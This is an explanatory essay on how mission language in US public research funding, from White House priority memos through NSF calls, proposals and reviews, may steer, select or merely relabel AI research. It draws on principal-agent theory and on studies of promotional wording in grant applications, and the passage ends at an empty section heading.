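# Mission language in public research funding and its effect on AI research

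## How a public goal reaches an AI research project

Mission language is wording that justifies research by its benefit to a public goal such as national security, economic competitiveness or health. Nearly every public agency that funds science uses it, and most expect the scientists they fund to use it too. In the United States, the practice dates back to the start of modern research funding. Vannevar Bush, who had directed the government's wartime science, argued in his 1945 report *Science: The Endless Frontier* that the state should pay for basic research, which seeks understanding without a specific application in view, because medicine, defence and industry would all depend on the results. In 1950 Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF) and included the nation's health, prosperity and defence in its founding act as goals alongside the progress of science.

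Artificial intelligence (AI) now attracts a great deal of mission language because governments see the field as a source of military and commercial advantage. It is less clear whether this language changes which problems researchers work on or only how they describe them. The answer depends largely on where in the funding process the language appears, who writes it and who has to take notice of it.

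In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a computer scientist at an American university applies to NSF for a grant to study why image-recognition systems fail on pictures that anyone could recognize. Before and after the application, other people describe the benefits of such work to their own audiences.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Where the public goal comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities memo | White House science and budget offices | Heads of agencies | The list of priorities itself |
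| Budget request | The agency, with the budget office | Congress | The case for each programme |
| Solicitation | Agency staff | Researchers | Programme description, sometimes the criteria |
| Proposal | The researcher | Reviewers and agency staff | Statement of benefits |
| Reviews | Outside scientists | The programme officer | Verdict on those benefits |
| Recommendation | The programme officer | Senior agency staff | Balance of the programme |
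| Award abstract | Researcher and programme officer | The public, Congress | Plain-language summary |
| Final report | The researcher | Programme officer, the public | Account of results |

### From the White House to the call for proposals

Each year the White House sends agencies a memo on research priorities, more than a year before the money becomes available. In the memo for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, Kratsios and Vought (2026) told agency heads to seek a larger share for foundational research. Michael Kratsios directs the president's science office, and Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which puts the president's budget together, so agencies have good reason to read the memo closely. On AI, they told agencies to treat as a central priority the Genesis Mission, which President Trump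 launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research within a decade using AI. They also told agencies to favour AI work that companies are unlikely to do themselves.

In the memo, Kratsios and Vought gave even the most abstract fields a public purpose. After listing topics in mathematics and computer science, from algorithms to the foundations of statistics, they added that these fields underpin communications networks, quantum computing and the modelling that fusion energy depends on.

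The goals change with the government. Axios' *AI tops White House FY2025 R&D priorities* (2023) reports that in August 2023 the same two offices put "trustworthy" AI first and told agencies to request funding for work against AI threats to truth, safety and civil rights. In September 2025, Kratsios and Vought warned agency heads that "American dominance is not guaranteed", according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). The project on failing image systems would have fitted the goals in either memo.

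An agency responds to a public goal with a budget request to Congress. In NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress*, the technology directorate promised to advance "American technological supremacy, national security, and community flourishing" and to out-compete foreign adversaries. A year later, NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) listed AI as a "Frontier Initiative". This language did not come with more money. The president asked for about $4 billion for NSF for 2027, a cut of roughly half, and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, down from $8.75 billion the year before, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026), a bulletin from a federation of behavioural-science societies. Congress had already rejected the cuts proposed for 2026, as George Mason University noted, and had funded NSF at about its 2025 level.

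The money then goes out through solicitations, the published calls in which a funder states its topics, aims and review criteria. On August 17, 2026, NSF released twelve of them, worth over $1.5 billion, and announced that they supported the top goal of the memo that Kratsios and Vought had issued less than four weeks earlier. Drafting twelve calls usually takes longer than that, so either NSF staff knew about the memo in advance or they added the White House's goal to calls they had already mostly written. The announcement doesn't make clear which.

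It also matters where in a call the goal appears. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, collected 40,514 funding notices that non-defence agencies published between 2009 and 2024. Every notice has a programme description, review criteria, restrictions and eligibility rules. Agencies use the description to give background and examples of what they would like to see, and the criteria to explain how they will judge applications. Bateyko and Levy found 407 notices in which agencies funded AI or encouraged its use, but only nine programmes with criteria or conditions specific to AI. They were looking for rules on how grantees use AI, so their count is only indirect evidence about goals like security. Still, it suggests that agencies readily promote things in the description but rarely carry them over into the scoring. In one call, for laser maps of building interiors, the National Institute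 of Standards and Technology described how it expected applicants to handle laser safety but left this out of the criteria. It also awarded points for a clear understanding of the programme's goals, so applicants had to work out for themselves what counted.

Researchers choose their own questions in an open competition, while the agency names the problem in a targeted call. NSF restated both its purpose and this distinction in a letter to the research community on September 10, 2026. Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, wrote that foundational research prepares technologies that will "strengthen economic competitiveness, enhance national security, and improve quality of life". Brian Stone, who is performing the duties of NSF director, was claiming that enough funding for foundational research as a whole will lead to useful technology, though nobody can say which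 projects it will come from. An applicant could agree with this claim without changing their project.

Stone also promised "investigator-driven" competitions in which scientists follow their curiosity "without regard to practical application or ancillary objectives". NSF will also run calls that it directs itself, including prizes, challenges and funding tied to milestones, with goals that match national missions. Even in these calls, Stone wrote, the agency will "specify the objective, never the method". Applicants to an open competition can mostly ignore the mission language, which appears in the letter and the press release, but in a targeted call the mission is the research topic.

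### From the proposal to the final report

The image-recognition project belongs in an open competition, but its author still has to write about benefits. Since 1997, NSF has judged proposals by two criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts. Intellectual merit is a project's potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts is its potential to benefit society and contribute to specific, desired social outcomes. NSF's guide for applicants has long required a one-page summary with a separate statement on each. In 2010 Congress listed outcomes that it wanted broader impacts to serve, including economic competitiveness, national security, better science teaching and a stronger technical workforce. The scientist could therefore propose the same experiments and write truthfully about safer self-driving cars, about enemies who doctor images to fool a drone, or about the doctoral students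 the grant will train.

Outside scientists review the proposal on both criteria and send their ratings to the programme officer, an NSF employee who is often on loan from a university. The officer weighs the reviews against the programme's overall mix of topics, risks and institutions and recommends what to fund, and a senior official then signs off. If two proposals have similar reviews, the agency's current priorities can decide between them at this stage, and the public sees neither the reviews nor the reasons. Since 2025 political appointees have also had a growing say at this stage. NSF is also trying other arrangements, including what Stone called "Golden Tickets", which let one reviewer champion a proposal that a panel seeking consensus would reject.

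After NSF decides to fund a project, it publishes an abstract. The researcher usually drafts it and the programme officer edits it, and NSF wants the text to show a lay reader how the project serves the national interest. Proposals and reviews are confidential but abstracts are free to download, so abstracts are the obvious source for studying the language of grants. However, they are finished after the funding decision, so reviewers may have seen a sentence about national security that appears in an abstract, or it may have been added later for Congress.

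When the grant ends, the researcher sends the programme officer a final report and writes a short account of the outcomes for the public. By then, promises about competitiveness pose little risk to the researcher. Agencies can recover money from grantees who stray from a grant's stated goals, but Bateyko and Levy point out that agencies rarely do so and that their oversight focuses more on fraud than on performance.

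### Science agencies and mission agencies

NSF is a science agency, a public funder whose main task is to support research in general. Most federal research money comes from other agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), most of it supports the particular missions of the agencies that spend it, such as defence, health or energy. A mission agency funds research because it expects the research to help it do its job.

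Under the defence department's grant rules, officials judge research proposals mainly on technical merit and on the work's potential relationship to the department's missions. In an NSF proposal, national security is one possible benefit among many, but a proposal to the Office of Naval Research is weak if the work has no plausible connection to the Navy or the wider department, however good the science.

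Defence funders also sort research into numbered budget categories. The 6 stands for the research and development part of the defence budget, and the next digit for the stage of the work. Category 6.1, basic research, is systematic study of the fundamental aspects of phenomena with no specific process or product in mind. Category 6.2, applied research, is study of how to meet a recognised and specific need. Higher numbers cover development, prototypes and testing. If the computer scientist took the image project to the Navy, 6.1 money might pay for a theory of why the systems fail, and 6.2 money for a method that keeps a drone's camera reliable in fog. An officer with only 6.1 funds could not pay for the work on the drone's camera.

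Defence agencies have favoured AI for some time. Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023), in *Spurring Science*, counted 19,459 federal AI grants between 2017 and May 2023. NSF awarded the most, about 8,800, followed by the Navy with 2,300 and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main health research funder, with 2,000. But AI accounted for 28% of the Navy's grants, compared with 13% of NSF's and 2% of NIH's.

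### How much AI research public money pays for

The official count of federal AI research spending comes from NITRD, the body that coordinates computing research across agencies. The count includes spending on projects that are mainly about AI and on the AI portion of projects on other subjects, such as robotics or data analysis. The totals below come from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) and combine both kinds of spending for each agency.

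| Federal AI research and development, $ million | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 |
| NSF | 825 | 890 | 517 |
| Defence, including its research agency DARPA | 806 | 855 | 636 |
| Energy, including nuclear security | 468 | 646 | 531 |
| All others | 543 | 536 | 391 |
| Total | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

NSF accounts for about a fifth of the 2025 total, and nearly all the rest comes from mission agencies. The last column shows what the president asked for in 2025. Congress refused the cuts to NSF and NIH, so spending in 2026 has probably fallen much less than the request implies. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), tallies individual awards and gives a higher figure. It counts $5.05 billion in AI-related grants in 2024, plus about $0.8 billion in contracts and similar agreements, of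 which the defence department made up 74%.

The data are much less complete for Britain and the European Union. Stanford HAI found no systematic data on research grants there and counted only public contracts. It put these at $454.4 million in the United Kingdom and $206.6 million in Germany in 2024, and at about $3.7 billion from 2013 to 2024 across the European countries it tracked, including the UK. These contracts are purchases, and the sums for long-term agreements are often ceilings that a government may never reach. The figures exclude the grants that universities win from UK Research and Innovation or the EU's Horizon Europe programme, so they cannot be used to calculate the publicly funded share of British or European AI research.

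Companies spend far more than this on AI research. US companies carried out $37.0 billion of AI research and development in 2022 and paid for $33.4 billion of it themselves, according to *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, a table from NCSES, the statistical office within NSF. That estimate is rough, because more than half of it comes from adjustments for companies that did not respond. If it is right, companies spent about $8.50 of their own money in 2022 for every dollar of federal AI research money in 2024. The gap is surely wider now. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, against $20.4 billion in public contracts and grants over the twelve years to 2024, although investors' money also buys computers, offices and advertising.

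Public funders have more influence over basic research. Across all fields, US businesses put 6% of their 2023 research and development spending into basic research and 79% into development, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. NCSES also reports that the federal government funded only 18% of all American research and development in 2022 but 40% of the basic research, more than any other funder. These statistics don't separate basic research from development for AI. If AI resembles other fields, public money matters most to university groups and their students, and large company laboratories can do without it. Schoeberl and Dohmen found that industry received 23% of federal AI grants, but 78% of the companies whose size they could establish had a hundred employees or fewer.

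## Redirection, selection, relabelling and decoration

After a funder announces a public goal, words about that goal usually become more common in the projects it funds. This can happen in four ways, and only two of them involve more research on the goal. The computer scientist from the previous section, who wants to know why image-recognition systems fail on easy pictures, can illustrate each. Suppose the funder now wants AI that serves national security.

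In redirection, a researcher works on a different problem than they otherwise would have because of the funder's aims. For example, a computer scientist puts aside the theory of failure to study how an enemy could fool a drone's camera. Evidence for redirection comes from comparing a researcher's publications before and after the award. But researchers also change topics for their own reasons, so a study needs to estimate what the researcher would have published without the grant, usually by looking at similar researchers who didn't win one.

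In selection, the funder gives the grant to someone who was already working on drones, and the computer scientist gets nothing. The funder's portfolio changes even though no researcher changes topic. Comparing each winner's papers before and after the award would miss this. Selection can be detected by comparing what the winners had published before they applied with the same record for earlier winners and unsuccessful applicants.

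In relabelling, a computer scientist applies for funding by describing the same research in new words. For example, the proposal is about hostile images, but the papers are still about the theory of failure. To detect this, someone has to compare the proposal with the papers that come out of the grant.

Decoration is mission language that changes neither who gets funded nor what they study. Relabelling means describing the same research in new words, whether or not those words affect the funding decision. The computer scientist's new words were decoration only if the application would have won without them. Even a true sentence about the doctoral students a grant will train is decoration if no reviewer gives it any weight. To prove that mission language is decoration, someone would have to compare similar applications with and without it and find no difference in who won or what they studied.

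Redirection and selection together make up steering, any real change in the research that gets done.

### An invented call for "secure AI"

Suppose a funder makes 100 awards a year for AI research, and 10 of them mention security and are about security. It then publishes a call for "secure AI", and the next year 40 of its 100 awards mention security. Of the 30 additional awards, 15 go to projects that would have won anyway under their old names. Another 10 go to established security researchers, who win in place of people working on other things. The last 5 go to researchers who change topic.

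| Awards after the call | Number | Award mentions security | Winner's earlier papers on security | Winner's later papers on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security projects, as before | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renamed projects | 15 | Yes | No | No |
| Established security researchers who displaced others | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers who changed topic | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Everything else | 60 | No | No | No |

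A word count shows a rise of 30 points, from 10% to 40%, but security research rose by only 15 points, from 10% to 25%. Comparing the winners' papers before and after the award would show only the 5 changes of topic, which might suggest that the call had done very little. The later papers give the correct total of 15 points, but dividing it into 10 points of selection and 5 of redirection also requires the earlier papers.

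Even the 15-point change applies only to this funder's portfolio. If the ten established security researchers would otherwise have done the same work with Navy money, the field as a whole has changed by less.

Real funding records contain similar gaps between proposals and papers. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares project descriptions with publications in European Union and NIH programmes. Where the descriptions moved towards patients and populations, the publications shifted less and still relied heavily on the vocabulary of basic biomedical research. Relabelling would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove relabelling, because scientists write papers for other scientists, who want to read about cells and proteins whatever the grant was for.

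*Untangling the Web of E-Research* (2009) compares funding texts with publications for 341 NSF projects on shared computing systems for science. "Collaborative" was the fourth most frequent term in the funding texts but fairly rare in the publications, while "Grid", a way of pooling computers, was far more prominent in the publications. The comparison relies on word clouds, which can't establish a statistical relationship. The projects may also have changed for practical reasons once the work began.

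### What happens to the same researcher's papers

Studies of redirection have mostly looked at targeted calls. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grant holders in physics, engineering and bioscience. They matched holders of thematic grants, whose aims the funder had proposed, with similar researchers whose grants had aims of their own, and used citations to sort both groups' papers into topics. The thematic grant holders changed topic more, but both groups tended to return to their original interests when the funding ended.

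In American energy research, how far grants shifted what scientists studied depended on the design of the call. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared grant holders with similar scientists and found that the grant holders' papers moved closer to the topic of the grant. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy department agency that deliberately recruits scientists from other fields, and smaller for NSF's general calls. The smaller effect is the better guide to what a sentence about national security would do in an open competition.

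Mancuso and Broström (2026) added a stricter comparison, between winning and losing applicants. Applicants moved towards the topic of a targeted call more than non-applicants did, but the losers moved about as fast as the winners, so the money can't have been the only cause. Perhaps preparing the application was enough to start people on a new topic, which would be redirection without a grant. Or perhaps people applied because they were already moving towards the topic. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have separated the two explanations.

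The answer also depends on whether a study looks only at papers from a grant or at everything the grant holder publishes. The Research on Research Institute's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* found that in Norway and Switzerland, papers acknowledging a targeted grant had a distinctive focus, but the grant holders' publications as a whole shifted no more than those of researchers with open grants. The study looked only at publications, so it could have missed patents or work with government departments. The result makes sense if researchers use the grant for the promised work and their other resources to continue their old work.

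### Selection repeated over years

Funders have good reason to prefer selection to redirection. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) argues that research outside a scientist's familiar area could have less impact, and that the most effective way to promote a topic is to fund people already working on it. Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, a review of how policy affects the content of research, report that reviewers in grant competitions also favour proposals linked to the applicant's earlier work. Researchers who want to start something new often have to fund it secretly from a grant for something else.

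One round of selection only moves money between people, but repeated rounds can change what the field works on, because grants also pay for doctoral students, who mostly learn their supervisor's topic, and universities like to hire people who can win grants. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of AI researchers work on security but selection gives them 20% of the awards every year. Each year 5% of researchers retire, and 20% of the new hires work on security, matching the awards. After ten years 14% of the field works on security, and after twenty years 16%, though no established researcher has changed topic. If security researchers keep winning twice their share as their numbers grow, the figures are 16% and 27%.

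This is slow compared with politics. The White House changed its goals for AI within about two years, but on these numbers a funder would need to keep the same priority for a decade to move the field by four to six points.

Funding that only selects among established researchers can also redirect students. A student who would otherwise have studied vision may join a security group because it has the only paid place. The funder's aims have then changed the student's research topic. Studies that follow grant holders don't detect this redirection.

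The wording of proposals may spread in a similar way. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), a practitioner's essay, argues that successful kinds of proposal become templates over several funding cycles, and the system then shifts towards research that people can credibly promise. The essay offers this as an observation, without measurements.

### The argument for decoration

Many scientists suspect that mission language is mostly talk, and there is a body of theory behind the suspicion. The political scientist David Guston wrote in *Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy* (1996) that "the problem of science policy is the problem of delegation". A government can't do research itself, so it pays people who can. Economists call the government in this arrangement the principal and the researchers its agents. The trouble is that agents usually know more than the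 principal. In *Between Politics and Science* (2000), Guston quotes the geologist John Wesley Powell, who told a congressional commission in 1884 that it was "impossible to directly restrict or control these operations by law".

The argument runs like this:

1. A funder can't closely observe what researchers do with its money.
2. Researchers know more than the funder about their work and what it could be used for.
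3. Researchers want to pursue their own questions, which often differ from the funder's.
4. The funder rarely punishes researchers who depart from their proposals.
5. So researchers promise what the funder wants and do what they would have done anyway.

Guston used two insurance terms to describe how delegation can fail. In adverse selection, the funder can't tell which applicants share its goals, so a project relabelled as security work may beat a real security project. In moral hazard, the funder can't tell whether the winner keeps pursuing the goal after the award. Guston's example is "bootstrapping", where researchers set aside part of one project's money to use on another.

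Institutions can do this too. In its 1993 science budget, the Dutch government named eight areas that universities had to strengthen. According to van der Meulen (1997), in *The Use of S&T Indicators in Science Policy*, universities drew up plans or showed that they had already strengthened these areas. The government lost track of what followed and could check only in general terms whether anyone had carried out its priorities.

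A year later van der Meulen modelled the relationship as a game, which Braun and Guston (2003) describe in *Principal–agent theory and research policy*. The funder chooses whether to trust or monitor, and the researcher chooses whether to comply. If the funder trusts, the researcher gains by ignoring the promise. If the researcher ignores it, the funder gains by monitoring. If the funder monitors, the researcher does better to comply, and the funder can then save the cost of monitoring by trusting again. One of them always has a reason to change, so the game has no stable Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone.

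The game can become stable if the same players expect to meet again. Van der Meulen thought funding agencies could help by balancing the two sides, and that peer review, agreement on goals and competition among researchers could also help. Braun and Guston report that Caswill, in an exploratory study of funding contracts, found that funders rarely monitor them and that scientists almost never abuse this freedom. This finding is awkward for the decoration argument, but the prospect of another grant explains it. If a researcher gains *g* by breaking a promise and would lose *p* if the funder found out, breaking it is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below *g/p*. Someone who could lose ten times what they would gain is better off keeping the promise if that chance is even slightly above one in ten.

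Weak monitoring doesn't by itself make mission language decorative. But if a promise is vague enough, such as one to "contribute to secure AI", researchers can keep it without changing what they do.

### The argument for steering

The argument for steering is about who gets the money in the first place:

1. Reviewers and officials judge proposals partly by how well they fit the funder's aims.
2. Among proposals of similar quality, those that fit better get the money.
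3. The money pays for staff and equipment, and most projects can't go ahead without them.
4. So fit with the funder's aims decides which research gets done.

Selection works even if nobody checks on the researcher afterwards. If a security group wins funding and a vision group loses, the security group hires the students. But reviewers judge a text, so selection fails if they can't tell a renamed project from a real one. Guston argues in *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000) that peer review helps with adverse selection because the government lets scientists from the same community choose. These reviewers know the field well enough to recognise a renamed project, though they may care less about the funder's goal than the funder does.

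The opening premise also holds better for defence agencies than for civilian ones. Defence agencies judge relevance to their missions, while civilian agencies seem to score it less often.

How much the need for money affects research depends on what other resources researchers have. Leydesdorff and Gauthier, as described by Gläser and Laudel, compared Dutch and Canadian scientists under national priority programmes. The Dutch had spare university money, so they could add research on the priorities, and their specialties grew. The Canadians had to use the programme money to keep their existing work going. Laudel and Weyer later found that the Dutch system no longer had this spare money, and that government priorities could make other fields disappear.

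Funding from other sources can also help researchers avoid a government's wishes. In 2001 the Bush administration limited federal funding to work on existing lines of human embryonic stem cells. American work on these cells fell until 2003, then recovered through international collaboration and work at elite universities with other money. French researchers could not avoid their government's restrictions this way, because the law required everyone to get permission and to show that the work was likely to bring significant therapeutic advances. Brunet and Dubois, whose study Gläser and Laudel also review, concluded that this pushed French work towards particular diseases and away from fundamental questions. This is strong evidence that a required justification can change research, though the French legal condition was much harder to avoid than a paragraph in a grant proposal.

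The steering argument should apply more strongly to university groups that train large AI models than to AI theorists, because those groups need computers they can seldom afford on their own, while theorists mainly need a salary and time. Morris argued from a British case study in 2000 that policies on the content of research affect researchers' behaviour more than policies on its management.

### Who writes the agenda

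In both arguments, the funder's aims reach researchers from outside. Guston called the relationship between funders and researchers a "two-way street", borrowing the phrase from the political scientist Terry Moe. In a 1993 comparison of mission agencies in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, Braun found that agencies form almost symbiotic relationships with the scientists they fund. This makes scientists more willing to accept political programmes, but governments then have to compromise on what the programmes contain. Defence agencies and AI researchers have often recruited each other in this way.

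If security researchers persuaded the funder to issue the call for "secure AI", the grants they won under it are poor evidence that officials changed anyone's mind. The money still changed the funder's portfolio, but established researchers helped choose the direction. A study would have to find out who was using the phrase before the call came out.

Officials and researchers can both use a mission phrase honestly without meaning the same thing by it. Guston uses the sociologists' term "boundary object" for something that different groups can work on together while each understands it in its own way. To an official, "secure AI" might mean a drone that an enemy can't fool, while to a computer scientist it might mean a theorem about errors.

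Over time, though, a loose phrase can bind the people who use it. Gläser and Laudel describe what Arie Rip called a promise-requirement cycle, in which scientists make promises to win money and funders then turn those promises into requirements for the whole field. Relabelling in one round can lead to redirection in the next, because an official who has read many proposals about security may ask for security results.

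Elizabeth Shove (2003), in *Principals, agents, actors and research programmes*, doubted that principal-agent theory could explain such effects. The theory allows for researchers who use a programme for their own ends, but Shove argued that it can't capture what happens when many researchers do this across many programmes. Braun and Guston replied that having many agents helps a principal only if they compete, so a funder should expect to lose control when the agents cooperate. This explains why the funder loses control but not where the field goes next, which also depends on whom universities train and hire.

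### Hard cases

Suppose a project is renamed to fit a security mission and wins funding only because of its new name. This is relabelling, because the research hasn't changed. The funder didn't select a project that already served its aims, and the language wasn't decoration, because it changed which project won. The mix of funded research has changed, but work on security hasn't increased. A study that measured only whether mission language affects success would count this as influence, while one that measured only the amount of security research would find no effect.

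A funding call might also lead a researcher to take up security two years earlier than planned. The call redirects their work only for those two years, so a study with a short follow-up would overstate the effect.

The hardest case to classify is a project that keeps its method but changes its dataset. Suppose the computer scientist has a method for finding the weak spots of image-recognition systems and applies it, with mostly the same code, to drone footage instead of ordinary photographs. Redirection means working on a different problem, so the classification depends on the problem the researcher's papers address. If they report that the method also works on drone footage, the change is little more than relabelling. If the footage raises new difficulties, such as fog or very small targets, and the researcher spends the grant on those, the project counts as redirection.

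The dataset may also redirect researchers who never applied for the grant. If the computer scientist publishes the footage, other groups may test their systems on it because it is free and already labelled, and some of them may start working on fog.

A count of words in this project's abstracts would show a sudden move into drones, but a method like Madsen and Nielsen's, which sorts papers by citations, might show hardly any movement, because the computer scientist would still be citing the same work on why image-recognition systems fail.

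## Whether the words win the grant

Testing whether mission language affects who wins requires comparing rejected applications with successful ones, but most studies of grant language have had only the winners' published abstracts. A group at Northwestern University has obtained both kinds of application, but it counted promotional language, meaning words such as "groundbreaking" that praise the proposed work regardless of its public goal. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of mission language, so the evidence on promotional words is the nearest substitute.

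### Thirty-five years of adjectives

Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, studied 901,717 abstracts of projects that NIH funded between 1985 and 2020. They found 1,888 adjectives whose frequency had changed significantly. Two of the researchers then read sample sentences for each adjective and counted a use as promotional if a reader could delete the adjective, or replace it with a neutral one, without losing information. If more than 30% of an adjective's uses were promotional, they classed it as hype.

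The list has 139 promotional adjectives, such as "novel", "robust" and "stellar". Of these, 130 became more common, and the share of abstracts with at least one rose from 72% to 97%. Adjectives overall made up about 104,000 of every million words in both 1985 and 2020, so promotional ones had replaced others.

Promotional words roughly doubled in frequency, from about 6,000 per million words to 13,000, according to Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) cites a rise of over 1,300% in the number of promotional words, which overstates the growth. That figure comes from the average increase per adjective, 1,378%, which is dominated by rare words such as "sustainable", which appeared once in 1985 and grew by 25,157%. Some promotional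 words have probably also weakened with use. By 2020 "novel" appeared in 36% of abstracts, and many reviewers may read it as "new".

Millar and two co-authors then looked for the same 139 adjectives in NIH's own calls and in the papers that NIH paid for.

| Documents | Years | Number | Use of the 139 adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH funding calls | 1992–2020 | 16,495 | Total up 41% |
| Abstracts of funded projects | 1985–2020 | 901,717 | 130 rose, 9 fell |
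| Journal abstracts from funded projects | 1985–2020 | 2,394,480 | 133 rose, 6 fell |

Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, found that for 55 adjectives, including "impactful" and "transformative", use in NIH's funding calls correlated over time with use in grant abstracts. They suggested that applicants were partly following NIH's lead. This is plausible, because NIH scores applications on significance and innovation, and one 2020 call asked for "creative, groundbreaking, paradigm-shifting, or transformative research". But two things that both grow for thirty years will usually correlate, and the study compared the same years in both sets of documents, so it can't establish who copied whom. It also didn't match individual calls with the applications they attracted.

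The match with journal abstracts was closer. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, found significant correlations for 128 of the 139 adjectives and suggested that scientists carry the phrasing of their grant applications into their papers. If they do, relabelling is harder to detect by comparing proposals with papers, since the papers may repeat the proposal's wording even where the research has not changed.

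### What an odds ratio of 1.47 means

Qiu and colleagues had the full text of 11,535 funded and rejected applications. Of these, 9,096 went to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of medical research in Denmark, and 2,439 went to NIH from Northwestern faculty. They measured the percentage of words in each application that were on the list of 139, then estimated how the chance of funding varied with it. They controlled for the applicant's earlier grants, publications, citations and gender, and for the year.

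Applications with more promotional words were more likely to win funding at both Novo Nordisk and NIH, with odds ratios of 1.47 and 1.51. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Novo Nordisk funded 17.4% of the applications, so the average odds were 0.174/0.826, or about 0.21. Each extra percentage point of promotional words multiplies the odds by 1.47, which gives 0.31, or a 23.6% chance of winning. A 47% rise in the odds is therefore a rise of about 36% in the chance of winning. Kellogg Insight's *Unique. Revolutionary. Fundamental. A Little Hype Can Help Scientists Win Grants* (2024), an article from Northwestern's business school, does not make this distinction and describes a 46% increase in the odds from Peng's study as an increase in the likelihood of success.

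An increase of one percentage point is also large. The average Novo Nordisk application had about 2,800 words, of which 28 were promotional, so adding a point means doubling them. One standard deviation, a more ordinary difference between two applicants, is 0.4 points, or 11 words. By the same calculation, an increase of that size raises the chance of funding from 17.4% to 19.7%.

The raw gap is even smaller. Promotional words made up 1.02% of funded applications at Novo Nordisk and 0.98% of unfunded ones, a difference of about one word per application. At NIH, they made up 0.93% and 0.89%, a difference of about three words in a much longer document. With thousands of applications, even a gap this small can be statistically significant. The NIH estimate is much less certain than the Novo Nordisk one, with a confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.11, and it comes from a single university.

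Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern in 16,730 applications, including 561 to NSF. This is only partly a replication, because the two studies share a word list, data sources and most of their authors.

### Why the words may not be the cause

Suppose a scientist has made a breakthrough and accurately calls the project "unprecedented," and reviewers fund it because of the breakthrough. Promotional words would then correlate with funding, even though removing them from this proposal or adding them to a weaker one would not change the outcome.

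Peng and colleagues favour a similar explanation. They scored each Novo Nordisk application for innovativeness by checking whether its bibliography combined journals that scientists rarely cite together. Applications with more promotional words scored higher, and when they won funding, the resulting papers appeared in more highly cited journals. Brian Uzzi, who worked on both Northwestern studies, told Kellogg Insight that scientists use these words "in a judicious way that reflects the true innovativeness of their work".

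If promotional words win grants because they point reviewers to innovative ideas, innovative applications should win more often. But Peng and colleagues themselves found no significant link between an application's innovativeness score and its funding. Either the score doesn't measure what reviewers mean by innovation or the words affect funding in some other way. Uzzi advised scientists to use more promotional language. If applicants followed this advice regardless of how good their ideas were, the words would stop reflecting innovation.

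To get closer to cause and effect, Peng and colleagues replaced promotional words in grant applications with neutral synonyms, such as "different" for "revolutionary", and had a language model score how positive each version sounded. With all the words replaced, the score fell for 88% of NSF applications and 92% of NIH ones. That drop was nearly guaranteed, since they had chosen the replacements to be neutral, and no reviewer read the altered versions. When they put both the score and the share of promotional words into one statistical model, only the share of promotional words still predicted funding success.

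An experiment with human readers gave a different result. Millar and Budgell, in *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*, added six promotional phrases, such as "carefully designed" and "this is the first study to", to abstracts from spinal care journals. They asked chiropractic students to rate the abstracts on a ten-point scale for rigour, novelty, the researchers' competence and how likely they were to apply the findings. Students saw either the original or the promotional version at random. Among the first 36 students, the promotional phrases changed the ratings by 0.067 points, which was not statistically significant.

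The trial has the right design for a causal question, but its sample is small, and its raters were students judging published results rather than experts choosing between proposals. It makes a large effect on judgements of merit less likely but can't rule out a small one, which could still decide between two proposals near the funding line.

### From praise to public goals

None of the 139 adjectives on the list names a public goal. The sentence "This project will increase national security and economic competitiveness" contains none of them, while "an unprecedented and exciting theory of knots" contains two. A few of the adjectives, such as "strategic", "scalable" and "safer", come close to mission language, but the Northwestern studies don't report separate results for them.

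The finding that applicants pick up words like "transformative" from a funder's calls probably carries over to mission language, since they can pick up "secure AI" with just as little effort. The trial's finding carries over less well. A reviewer learns nothing from praise that they can't judge from the proposal itself, but an official may learn from a sentence about drones which programme or budget the project belongs to.

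This makes a correlation between mission language and success even harder to interpret. If applications that mention security win more often, the words may have swayed reviewers, or the funder may have selected for security research. Controlling for the applicant's record, as Qiu and colleagues did, wouldn't separate these explanations, because the research topics would still differ. A good test would hold the research constant by randomly giving experienced reviewers the computer scientist's proposal on image-recognition failures with or without a paragraph on national security. Programme officers would need to take part too, since they can favour an agency's priorities when reviews are close.

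The samples also have little to do with AI. Nearly all the applications were in medicine or biology, and the few hundred submitted to NSF came from one university.

### What applicants promise under broader impacts

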